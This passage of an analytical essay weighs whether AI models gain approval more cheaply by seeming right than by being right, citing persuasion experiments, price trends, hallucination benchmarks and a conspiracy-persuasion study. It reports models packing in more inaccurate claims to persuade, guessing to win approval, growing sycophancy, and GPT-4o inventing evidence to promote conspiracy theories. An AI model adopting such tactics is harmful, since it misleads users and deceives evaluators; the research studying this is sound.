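The drafts also add to the computation required. Computation per reply grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so 12 drafts from a model with 8 billion parameters take about as much as one draft from a model with 96 billion, which is still less than one draft from Llama-3.1-405B. Whether the small system uses less computation overall depends mostly on the reward model, which is the larger of its two parts if the estimates of GPT-4o's compute are even roughly right.

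### What "cheap" leaves out

The reward model also needed human data. Its 56,283 training conversations averaged 9 minutes each, which adds up to more than 8,400 hours of people's time. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people being persuaded in their 2026 experiments about £12 an hour. At that rate, the conversations would cost about £100,000, not counting the surveys before and after each one, the recruitment platform's fees, and the researchers' work. Even several times this amount would be trivial for a company that trains leading models, and far less than the price of a model with ten times the compute of GPT-4o. In money terms, persuasion by selection is cheap, including for commercial models, where it adds only 0.63 points.

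The data may be harder to get than the money. Text written for other purposes doesn't record whether it changed a reader's mind, so somebody has to run conversations and measure opinions before and after. Hackenburg and colleagues did not publish most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because transcripts labeled with their effects on people could help others train persuasive models.

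A developer that trains on approval doesn't face this obstacle. It already pays evaluators or collects user ratings to make the model useful, and those ratings also contain whatever information there is about what makes a wrong answer look right. Training puts the preferred behavior into the weights, so the developer doesn't need to generate a dozen drafts for every reply afterward. The extra expense of faked approval could therefore be close to zero, well below the cost of political persuasion in these experiments. The effect could still be small, though. Even with tens of thousands of conversations and a reward model built for the purpose, selecting among drafts barely made the commercial models more persuasive, and imitating thousands of successful conversations did not reliably make the open models more persuasive.

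## Why more factual claims persuade, and why more of them are wrong

Step 3 of the argument is that models become more persuasive by making many factual claims, and that more of those claims are wrong. The first part is about why people change their minds, the second is about accuracy, and either could be true without the other.

### Persuasion and the number of claims

In the *Science* study, telling the model to supply facts, evidence and research findings worked better than any other strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate its effect at 10.60 points, 27 percent more than the 8.34 points from a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Letting the model mix methods did 1.37 points better than the basic instruction. Appealing to the participant's moral values did 0.78 points worse, and listening at length before arguing did 1.53 points worse.

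This ranking largely follows information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. In the third experiment, which used only commercial models, conversations averaged 21.8 claims under the information strategy, 12.4 when the model could mix methods, 4.3 under the basic instruction, and just over 2 under moral appeals and long listening. Across strategies and experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38).

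The researchers assigned the strategies at random, so differences between participants can't explain the pattern. But telling a model to supply evidence also changes the length and tone of a conversation, and the content of the claims seems to matter as well as their number. In the third experiment, models told to emphasize what other people think made 12.0 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as under the basic instruction, and persuaded people slightly less. A poll result is a checkable claim, but it may be a weaker reason to support a policy than evidence that the policy works.

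The gain per claim also seems to shrink as claims accumulate. When GPT-4o discussed the large set of issues in the first experiment, the information strategy added 6.4 claims and 2.65 points compared with the basic instruction. In the third experiment, it added 17.5 claims and 2.81 points. The comparison is loose because the models differed, but nearly three times as many extra claims produced roughly the same gain. The figure of 0.30 points per claim is an average over the strategies, including the two that made few claims and worked badly, so it would be a poor guide to the effect of going from 20 claims to 40.

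Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that information density, measured by the number of claims, explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75 percent among commercial models. They first trained a machine-learning model to predict the number of claims from the experiment, the persuading model, its post-training, the strategy and the use of personal information. They then measured how much these predictions helped to predict participants' final attitudes, as a share of the most that knowing the condition could help. The 44 percent therefore refers to differences between conditions, which are small next to the differences between people. It also includes the effects of anything that tends to change along with the number of claims.

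The reward model's results don't fit this account well. When it selected the replies of the two Llama models, persuasion rose by 2.32 points and the number of claims by 1.15. At 0.30 points per claim, these would account for only 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the reward model had less effect on both measures with commercial models, which is consistent with their explanation. But most of the gain for the Llama models probably came from something else, such as better-chosen claims or replies that dealt more directly with the participant's reasons. A model can therefore become much more persuasive without making many more factual claims, and someone who monitored only the number of claims would miss most of the change.

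### Accuracy does not fall with every gain

The fact-checking model rated 81 percent of all claims in the study as accurate. The information strategy lowered accuracy considerably in the most persuasive models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under the information strategy, compared with 78 percent under the others. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in the second experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in the third. It fell less for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

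GPT-4.5's accuracy under the same instructions differed by 12 to 16 points between experiments a few weeks apart, about as much as the information strategy changed it. Comparisons within an experiment are therefore more reliable than absolute levels. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and claim accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
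|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, same post-training | +1.83 | Higher |
| Information strategy | +2.29 over the basic instruction | −10 to −16 in GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o, compared with other strategies |
| Reward model, two Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Reward model, commercial models in the third experiment | +0.80 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
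| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |

According to the study's abstract, where post-training and prompting made models more persuasive, they also "systematically decreased factual accuracy". Three rows of the table clearly fit this description.

Larger models, by contrast, were both more persuasive and more accurate when the researchers had post-trained them in the same way. This pattern did not hold among commercial models. In the second experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were wrong, roughly the same share as for the small Llama model. The share for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points lower. Developers' post-training can apparently hide the effect of size on accuracy, just as it hides the effect on persuasiveness.

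The reward model made commercial models more persuasive while their accuracy barely changed, but this is only weak evidence of another exception. In the Llama models, accuracy fell by about one point for each point of persuasion gained. At that rate, the commercial models would have lost 0.8 points of accuracy, which is within the interval around the measured change (−1.08 to 0.47).

Supervised fine-tuning is a better test of whether making a model more persuasive has to make it less accurate. Llama models fine-tuned on successful conversations became almost 5 points more accurate, made slightly more claims, and were no less persuasive. Many of those conversations probably came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have learned to imitate a more accurate model. Combining fine-tuning with the reward model kept the reward model's full gain in persuasion, about 2.6 points over the original models.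 If the two effects on accuracy add up, the combined models were also about 2.7 points more accurate than the originals.

A developer who wanted both improvements could therefore have achieved them with methods from the same experiment. The table also shows no fixed ratio between accuracy lost and persuasion gained. The newer GPT-4o lost 3.6 points of accuracy for each point of persuasion it gained, nearly four times the rate for the Llama models with the reward model. Its lower accuracy and greater persuasiveness may not have had the same cause.

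### More claims and a higher error rate

The trade-off is clearest in the conditions that combined the most effective model, strategy, personalization and post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to identify the 500 conversations with the largest predicted effects, making each prediction without using that conversation's own result. The actual persuasion effect in those conversations averaged 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among participants who had initially disagreed with the position, it averaged 26.1 points.

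The models made 22.5 claims per conversation under these conditions, and 30.0 percent of the claims were wrong. The averages for the study were 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent. Multiplying these figures gives about 15.8 accurate and 6.8 inaccurate claims in a highly persuasive conversation, against 4.7 and 0.9 in an average one. (The results are approximate because the researchers calculated the error share separately for each conversation before averaging.)

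The number of accurate claims more than tripled, while the number of inaccurate ones rose more than sevenfold. The most persuasive models gave participants about 11 more accurate claims and 6 more inaccurate ones, rather than replacing accurate claims with inaccurate ones.

A longer list of claims will contain more errors even if each claim is as reliable as before. At an error rate of 16 percent, 22.5 claims would include 3.6 wrong ones. A highly persuasive conversation contains 3.2 more errors than that because its error rate is higher. The larger number of claims therefore accounts for a little less than half of the 5.9 errors it has beyond the average conversation. It also has 16.9 more claims than the average conversation, so the additional errors equal about 35 percent of the additional claims.

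The error rate may be higher because a model runs out of well-documented facts about an issue, such as police use of live facial recognition. Its first few claims can be ones that appear in many sources, but to make twenty or more, it may need exact figures and findings from obscure reports, which are easier to get wrong. Another possible reason is that the most persuasive conditions included more conversations with less accurate models, such as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

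Part of the increase could be measurement error. The fact-checking model may have given low scores to true claims that it couldn't confirm online. Such claims should be more common when a model uses obscure sources. The comparison with professional fact-checkers can't rule this out, because it covered only one older model.

### Whether falsehoods persuade better

Even if persuasion and errors are reliably linked, the errors may not be what persuades people. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B in one condition to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points compared with the ordinary information strategy, but persuasion changed by −0.73 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They regard this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a byproduct of persuasion rather than a cause.

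The evidence is weaker than it looks because the instruction changed the error rate so little. Models in that experiment made about nine claims per conversation under the information strategy. If Llama-3.1-405B was typical, raising the error rate by 2.5 percentage points added about 0.23 wrong claims per conversation, or roughly one every four conversations. Even if each wrong claim had been one point more persuasive than the accurate claim it replaced, the average effect would have risen by only 0.2 points, which the experiment was too small to detect.

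The model may also have fabricated claims mostly where it would have made mistakes anyway. So the result shows that telling this model to fabricate was not a useful way to make it more persuasive, but it doesn't show how persuasive a carefully invented claim is compared with a true one.

The researchers also analyzed the average change in attitude across all the conditions of each experiment. Their model has the form

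attitude change = c + β·T + γ·W

where T is the total number of claims and W is the number of wrong ones. An accurate claim adds β, and an inaccurate claim adds β + γ. The coefficient γ therefore measures how much more a wrong claim persuades than a right one. In none of the three experiments was γ significantly greater than zero.

Because the total number of claims is held constant, γ measures the effect of replacing an accurate claim with a wrong one. If γ is zero, wrong claims persuade as well as accurate ones, not that they have no effect. The analysis doesn't support the idea that falsehoods persuade better, but it can't exclude a modest difference. Conditions with more claims generally had more wrong claims too, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of their accuracy.

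### Slowing the AI down

The June 2026 comparison of language models with expert humans tested the effect of volume more directly. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations, and the researchers measured the attitudes or donations of 6,923 people. Each participant exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system without knowing which.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of human persuaders:

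- 132 ordinary Prolific workers
- 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants
- 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm

The debaters had eight hours of paid preparation on average and could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI still had a larger effect on political attitudes than any of the human groups. The difference was 8.2 points for the ordinary workers, 5.6 for the tournament group, 5.9 for the canvassers, and either 4.6 or 6.0 for the debaters, depending on the statistical model. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked with AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked with a canvasser.

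The AI systems also wrote far more than the humans. A debater needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the average AI reply had 294 words and appeared in less than a second. The researchers therefore added a condition in which they delayed the AI's replies by 92 seconds on average, to match the human pace, and told it to write short messages. Because the models followed length instructions only loosely, the researchers adjusted the target every day to keep the overall average close to the debaters', and the messages ended up averaging 55 words.

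These limits reduced the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 and lowered the persuasion effect by 4.2 points. The researchers compared the AI, with and without the limits, to debaters who returned for a second round after more coaching. The AI outperformed the debaters by 4.1 points without the limits, but the estimated difference was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6) with them.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between strategies, because the models and the basic strategy stayed the same. Participants' ratings also suggest that information was the main difference. On 100-point scales, ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

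However, the limits reduced the number of claims, the amount of text and the speed of the replies all at once. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of counterarguments, so speed or length could have its own effect. When they analyzed the numbers of claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly related to persuasion. The AI systems used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, so emphatic language did not explain the systems' lead.

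The total number of claims seems to matter more than how densely a model packs them. Multiplying average reply length by average number of turns gives about 1,900 words for an AI conversation without limits and 350 for one with limits. That is one claim per 52 words without limits and one per 29 with them. The slower, limited AI packed its claims more densely but was less persuasive.

The researchers also compared 13 conditions from the first two experiments, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion between these conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. If participants had responded only to accurate claims, counting just those should have made the prediction better, not worse. With only 13 conditions, one or two inaccurate models could produce much of this difference.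 But a separate analysis also suggests that participants didn't respond only to accurate claims, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly related to persuasion.

The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy was not universal here either. AI as a group was more persuasive than every human group, but some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

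### What the debaters learned

The results for the coached debaters seem to contradict the idea that the number of claims drives persuasion. Forty-three of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what AI would have written at any point. Afterward they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent. Their persuasion effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (−0.5 to 2.5).

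But a 54 percent increase is small compared with the gap in the number of claims between humans and AI. The figures imply that debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6, while AI made 37. Going from 3 to 37 takes about 3.6 doublings. If these account for the whole 6.0-point gap in persuasion between the debaters and AI before coaching, each doubling is worth about 1.7 points. A 54 percent increase is about 0.6 of a doubling, so it should add about 1.0 point. The researchers measured an effect of that size, which the experiment could not reliably distinguish from zero.

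The tie between the coached debaters and the slower AI is harder to explain. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters made 4.6, a difference of roughly 1.4 doublings. By the same calculation, the AI should have led by about 2.3 points, but the upper end of the interval is only 1.6. The AI's conversations were also longer, averaging 6.4 turns against 4.7.

The debaters evidently achieved more with each claim. A regression in the paper supports this, though not conclusively. With the number of claims held constant and the slower AI included, human persuaders were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI (−0.1 to 3.0). Perhaps the debaters chose better arguments or responded more closely to what the other person had written. Together with the reward model's result, this suggests that making many claims is only one of several ways to persuade, though it is the one in which AI has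 the clearest advantage over people.

### What inaccuracy costs a persuader

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better, and their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without examining them closely. Under all three explanations, a false claim can persuade as well as a true one if the person doesn't recognize it as false.

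Participants rarely seem to have recognized false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong correlated at only 0.05 with participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Persuaders therefore faced almost no penalty for being wrong in these conversations. The participants chatted for about a quarter of an hour and had no particular reason to check what they read, so the penalty could be larger when the reader's job is to find mistakes.

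The persuasive benefit of inaccurate claims was also limited. At 0.30 points per claim, the 6.8 inaccurate claims in the most persuasive conversations would account for about 2 of the 15.9 points, and probably less if each additional claim adds less. A persuader would lose up to 2 points by deleting them, but the experiments give no evidence that it would lose anything by replacing them with accurate ones. Inaccuracy mainly saves the persuader effort, because it can keep adding claims without checking them or finding better ones.

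If evaluators responded to individual claims as these participants did, they would approve correct and wrong claims about equally often, so *a* and *b* in the approval formula would be about equal. Under Rad and colleagues' model, accuracy would then drift, and it would decline consistently only under some additional pressure. Rewarding the number of claims could create that pressure, because a model that had run out of well-supported facts could still raise its score by adding doubtful claims.

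## Whether correct answers have been getting cheaper too

Step 4 compares the cost of seeming right with the cost of being right, and the persuasion experiments measured only the first. Researchers who study AI prices have measured something close to the second, which is the cost of getting a correct answer from a model. Their estimates mostly cover exam questions, mathematics and programming, where software or an answer key can check the answer. The cost has fallen quickly on those tasks.

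### The price of a given score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked how much it cost to reach the same score on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, AIME contains competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real software. For each model, the researchers counted the tokens it used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. They then fitted the equation

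ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ · t

where s is the share of problems the model solved and t is the date in years. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price when the score stays the same. For the science questions it works out at about −1.67, which means that the same score became 5.3 times cheaper each year. This estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cares about cost would choose among those.

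How fast the price fell depends heavily on the score. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market instead of the cheapest options, combining 21,024 posted prices with estimates of each model's capability from thousands of benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year. The whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at about the old price, and that price per token at constant capability did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

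The price per token can mislead because many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, using more tokens. Zhu tried three ways of estimating the price per completed task. Two gave an increase and one gave a decrease, and all three intervals include zero. The paper's first version reported a per-task result, which Zhu withdrew in the November 2026 revision. The data contain only one measurement of each model's token use per task, from the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply it to every earlier month.

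Zhu also cites a very different estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. They found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The two results are compatible because Emberson and Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach each level, and Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models they identified as cheapest. The cheapest way is more relevant to step 4 because a developer who wants correct answers can choose it.

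| Estimate | Held constant | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | Score | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | Score | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, software | Score | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) |
| Zhu, per token | Estimated capability | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Zhu, per completed task | Estimated capability | No reliable change |

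The intervals are 90 percent for the first three rows and 95 percent for the fourth. The software estimate comes from only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found much faster declines, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance, but it measured the price per token, not per answer.

All these figures use benchmark scores as a measure of ability. Zhu could test nine of the main benchmarks for signs that models had seen the questions during training, and six showed a pattern consistent with this. If the models had seen the questions, part of the decline is in the price of remembered answers, which are of little use on new questions.

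### Harder problems

It is getting cheaper to match a score that models have already reached, but more expensive to get the best available score. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark grew 3-fold to 18-fold a year. In their example, computation becomes 10 times cheaper but the next percentage point takes 100 times as much of it, so the best score costs 10 times more than before.

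Step 4 depends on this second price because developers have reason to train on tasks that their models often fail. They are therefore usually paying for the next correct answer, and the cost of reaching a fixed score doesn't measure what that answer costs.

Difficult problems have also become cheaper to solve after models first managed to solve them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that software can verify. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of scoring about 27 percent on it fell to roughly a third between April and December 2025, equivalent to about a fivefold drop per year.

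Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, compared the cost of AI with the cost of human labor using data from METR, which measures the length of tasks models can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. At the task length where each model succeeds half the time, the cost of using the model relative to paying a person has not been rising as models improve. Longer tasks require more computation, but a person would also have to be paid for more hours. Models improved about as fast at a fixed cost as they did overall.

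These are prices for using a finished model, whereas step 4 is about the cost of changing a model through training. The two are related because a model training on hard tasks has to write huge numbers of attempts, and each attempt costs about as much as an answer to a customer. But we can't infer much from the price about how many attempts a model needs before it improves.

Part of the decline comes from better hardware, which lowers the cost of convincing wrong answers as much as correct ones. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improvements lower costs by 30 percent a year, and removing this effect reduces the yearly fall for the science questions from 5.3-fold to 3.7-fold. Only improvements that help one kind of answer more than the other can change their relative cost, and the price data don't separate those improvements from the rest.

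### Factual errors and guessing

Factual questions are a middle case. A user who asks one usually can't tell whether the answer is right, but researchers can write questions whose answers they already know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Its main score is

index = 100 × (share of correct answers − share of wrong answers)

so declining to answer counts as zero. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0, which means they were right barely more often than they were wrong. A year later the best score was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The company had revised the benchmark in the meantime, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but a change this large probably reflects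 real progress.

The index reflects both what a model knows and how willing it is to guess. In Artificial Analysis' current results, *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers, at 68 percent, but an index of only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22 percent of questions wrongly and given no real answer to the other 10 percent. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), from a secondary news site, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 4.2 percent of the questions it did not get right. If that figure is accurate, Carbon's index of 54 implies that it was right on about 56 percent of all questions, wrong on 2 percent, and gave no real answer to the other 42 percent. On these figures, Fable gave more correct answers than Carbon but also more than ten times as many wrong ones.

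Making a model larger does not reliably stop it from guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that larger open-weight models knew more facts but did not consistently have a lower hallucination rate, the measure Voss reports for Carbon. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist. The largest models tested from two families, Qwen 3-32B and Llama 3-70B, invented answers more often than mid-sized ones, and in some cases more often than the smallest. Specialized training had mixed effects. On made-up biomedical terms, a small Google model hallucinated 90 percent of the time and its medical version 47 percent, but specialized versions of a Mistral model did worse than the original.

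A common explanation for hallucination is that developers reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students facing a hard exam. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimize models for such tests. They recommend changing how the main benchmarks score uncertainty, arguing that adding separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

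The same reasoning applies to approval. Let *q* be the probability that the model's best guess is right, and *d* the share of evaluators who approve when it admits that it doesn't know. Guessing wins more approval if

q·a + (1 − q)·b > d

which, as long as *a* is larger than *b*, means that *q* must exceed (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). On an ordinary benchmark, *a* is 1 and both *b* and *d* are 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Suppose instead that evaluators approve 80 percent of correct answers, 40 percent of wrong ones, and 30 percent of admissions of ignorance. The threshold is then negative, and the model should guess even when it is certain to be wrong. If evaluators caught more errors and approved only 10 percent of wrong answers, guessing would pay only when the model had at least a 29 percent chance of being right.

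These approval rates are invented, and the real value of *d* is uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models learn a preference for confident, fluent answers from the people who rate them. If so, *d* is low, and training on approval makes models guess more. But the paper relies on earlier work about raters and doesn't measure how much guessing this preference causes.

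A test of everyday questions illustrates why *b* may be high. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the British fact-checking charity's chatbot benchmark, put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks in the summer of 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots were usually right but gave their wrong answers in the same confident tone. One question asked how many migrants had reached the United Kingdom in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini once answered 12,210, which wrongly included the arrivals on August 1 because it had subtracted only July's arrivals from the total up to that date. To notice the error, a reader would have to redo the calculation from official statistics.

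Some errors have become much rarer. A team including researchers at Stanford reran tests for 50 published quirks of language models on 20 models released between 2024 and 2026. According to UA.News' *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать академические ссылки*, which summarizes a report in *Nature*, nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, and newer models had almost stopped inventing academic references. But three tendencies had become stronger, including approving of whatever the user prefers. Anyone can look up a reference, while there is no standard way to check whether a user's preference deserves approval. This fits the idea that correctness improves fastest where checking is easy, but two behaviors from an analysis that has not been peer reviewed are weak evidence for it.

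### What a small model can and cannot buy

The best argument for step 4 is that a model can't produce some correct answers at any reasonable price. Using a reward model to select its replies made Llama-3.1-8B about as persuasive as GPT-4o, but the same method would do much less for its ability to solve hard problems.

Persuasiveness comes in degrees, so one of 12 drafts will nearly always be somewhat more persuasive than the average, but answers are often either right or wrong, and all 12 can be wrong. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, 12 attempts have a 72 percent chance of including a correct answer, which a perfect checker would find. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is only 1.2 percent. Epoch AI makes a similar point about reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely), which has let models do tasks they previously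 could not do with any amount of extra computation while answering.

In this case, Δ*p* in the approval formula is close to zero however much the developer spends. Suppose a model is right on 30 percent of tasks, and evaluators approve 80 percent of its correct outputs and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 52 percent. Raising the false-approval rate from 40 to 50 percent would add 7 points. To gain as much by being right, the model would have to solve 47.5 percent of the tasks instead of 30 percent. If it can't solve more tasks, the only way to gain approval on the ones it gets wrong is to make its wrong outputs look right, however much that costs.

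This argument holds only if the model's wrong answers can become more convincing, which the political experiments don't test. It also describes a single moment, and the price of high scores has been falling 31-fold a year, so abilities that only the most expensive models had in one year can be cheap the next. A developer who wants correct answers would also normally start with a better model than an 8-billion-parameter one.

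### Why larger models could favor correctness

The same findings can also support the opposite conclusion. If larger models are only slightly more persuasive but much more competent, developers who keep building them are mostly gaining competence.

Suppose a smaller model is right on 50 percent of tasks, and evaluators approve 80 percent of its correct outputs and 40 percent of its wrong ones. A larger model is right on 70 percent of tasks and is slightly more persuasive, so evaluators approve 82 percent of its correct outputs and 42 percent of its wrong ones. Overall approval rises from 60 to 70 percent. Approved correct outputs grow from 40 to about 57 percent of all outputs, and approved wrong outputs shrink from 20 to about 13 percent, because the larger model is wrong less often. The share of approved outputs that are wrong drops from a third to 18 percent, even though each wrong output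 is more convincing.

The gain in the reliability of approval disappears if the developer then moves to harder tasks and the model is again right only half the time. At the new approval rates, 34 percent of approved outputs would be wrong, slightly more than before. The larger model would still be more useful because it would be doing harder work.

A second argument is that supervised fine-tuning in the *Science* study made the Llama models more accurate, although Hackenburg and colleagues were not trying to improve accuracy. Post-training can therefore increase accuracy as well as persuasiveness.

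But a developer who trains on approval benefits from accuracy only if it raises approval. If each factual claim counts as an output, and evaluators again approve 80 percent of correct claims and 40 percent of wrong ones, the 4.89-point accuracy gain from fine-tuning would raise approval by about 2 points (0.4 × 4.89). The 2.22-point accuracy loss with the reward model would lower approval by about 0.9 points, so that method would still come out ahead if its more persuasive style raised approval of all claims by just 1 point. Evaluators who couldn't tell correct claims from wrong ones, as participants in the persuasion experiments mostly couldn't, would neither reward the gain nor penalize the loss. Supervised fine-tuning shows that accuracy is available at a modest cost, but training on approval will favor accuracy only if evaluators can recognize it.

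### Comparing opinion points with test scores

Whether persuasion costs less than correctness depends on how much of each is compared. A point of persuasion is a shift in people's average agreement, while a point on a benchmark is one percent of a particular set of problems. There is no basis for equating the two, so asking which point is cheaper is meaningless. Approval could provide a common unit if researchers measured how many more approvals each kind of improvement brings from the same evaluators, but the persuasion and price studies did not measure this.

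Even scores on different benchmarks are hard to convert into one another. When Zhu removed the six suspect benchmarks from the capability scale, the ranking of models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the distances between models did change. Under one of Zhu's methods, the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 59 to 32 percent. Converting between a capability scale and an opinion scale would be harder still, because the two measure different qualities.

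A claim about a trend doesn't require a common unit for correctness and persuasion. If the price of a fixed benchmark score fell by half in a year and the price of a fixed persuasion effect fell by three quarters, persuasion would have become relatively cheaper in any units. The answer could still depend on the choice of score and effect, as the range from 1.7-fold to 31-fold on the science questions suggests. The larger obstacle is that the comparison requires the price of persuasion at two dates. The *Science* study provides at most one, and the 2026 comparison with human experts did not estimate what the same effect would have cost a year earlier.

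The first three steps therefore show at most that a cheap change makes some models more persuasive and less accurate. The reward model's effect on the two Llama models is the clearest example. Together, the steps don't support step 4, because they don't include what it costs to make answers correct or how the cost of persuasion has changed over time.

For tasks with checkable answers, the price data are evidence against the claim that seeming right is becoming cheaper than being right. The cost of achieving a given score on these tasks has fallen severalfold a year, so the cost of convincing people would have had to fall even faster for the claim to hold.

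The tasks that matter for step 6 are those without an automatic check, and the price studies barely cover them. Zhu's data include two benchmarks designed to measure economically valuable work, but only 11 and 12 of the 782 models have scores on them. It remains plausible that a convincing answer costs less than a correct one on many tasks without an automatic check, particularly those that a model rarely gets right. Whether the gap is growing depends partly on how well the skills models learn on checkable problems carry over to other work. A November 2026 test summarized in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* suggests that these skills carry over only partly. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the institute's index of benchmark performance, but when its staff gave them and four other models real tasks from their own jobs, no model met the standard the staff expect of an employee.

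## Whether the loss of accuracy comes from what models are trained and told to do

Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to change people's minds, and in some conditions a reward model picked the replies most likely to succeed. Nothing in the *Science* study rewarded truth. The models may therefore have lost accuracy only because of their instructions and training, and a developer who asked for accuracy might get it. Researchers have found evidence that instructions and training both matter. Changing the instructions made models more accurate, and models from different developers differed in accuracy even when their instructions were identical.

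### An instruction to be truthful

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 3,996 American adults. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned each to a text conversation with a model that argued for or against the theory. Participants then rated their confidence again. The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies with this design had found almost no change among people who talked with AI about something else. A fact-checking model with web access classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true.

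The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, had fine-tuned to remove nearly all its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the researchers told the model to argue as a confident expert and explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. In the third, they withdrew this permission and added a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments.

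| GPT-4o version and instructions | Change in belief when promoting (points) | Change in belief when debunking (points) | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, may invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, truth constraint | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

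A claim counts as false here if the fact-checking model scored it below 40 out of 100. Without the constraint, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. With the constraint, it still debunked them about as well, but its effect when promoting them fell by more than half.

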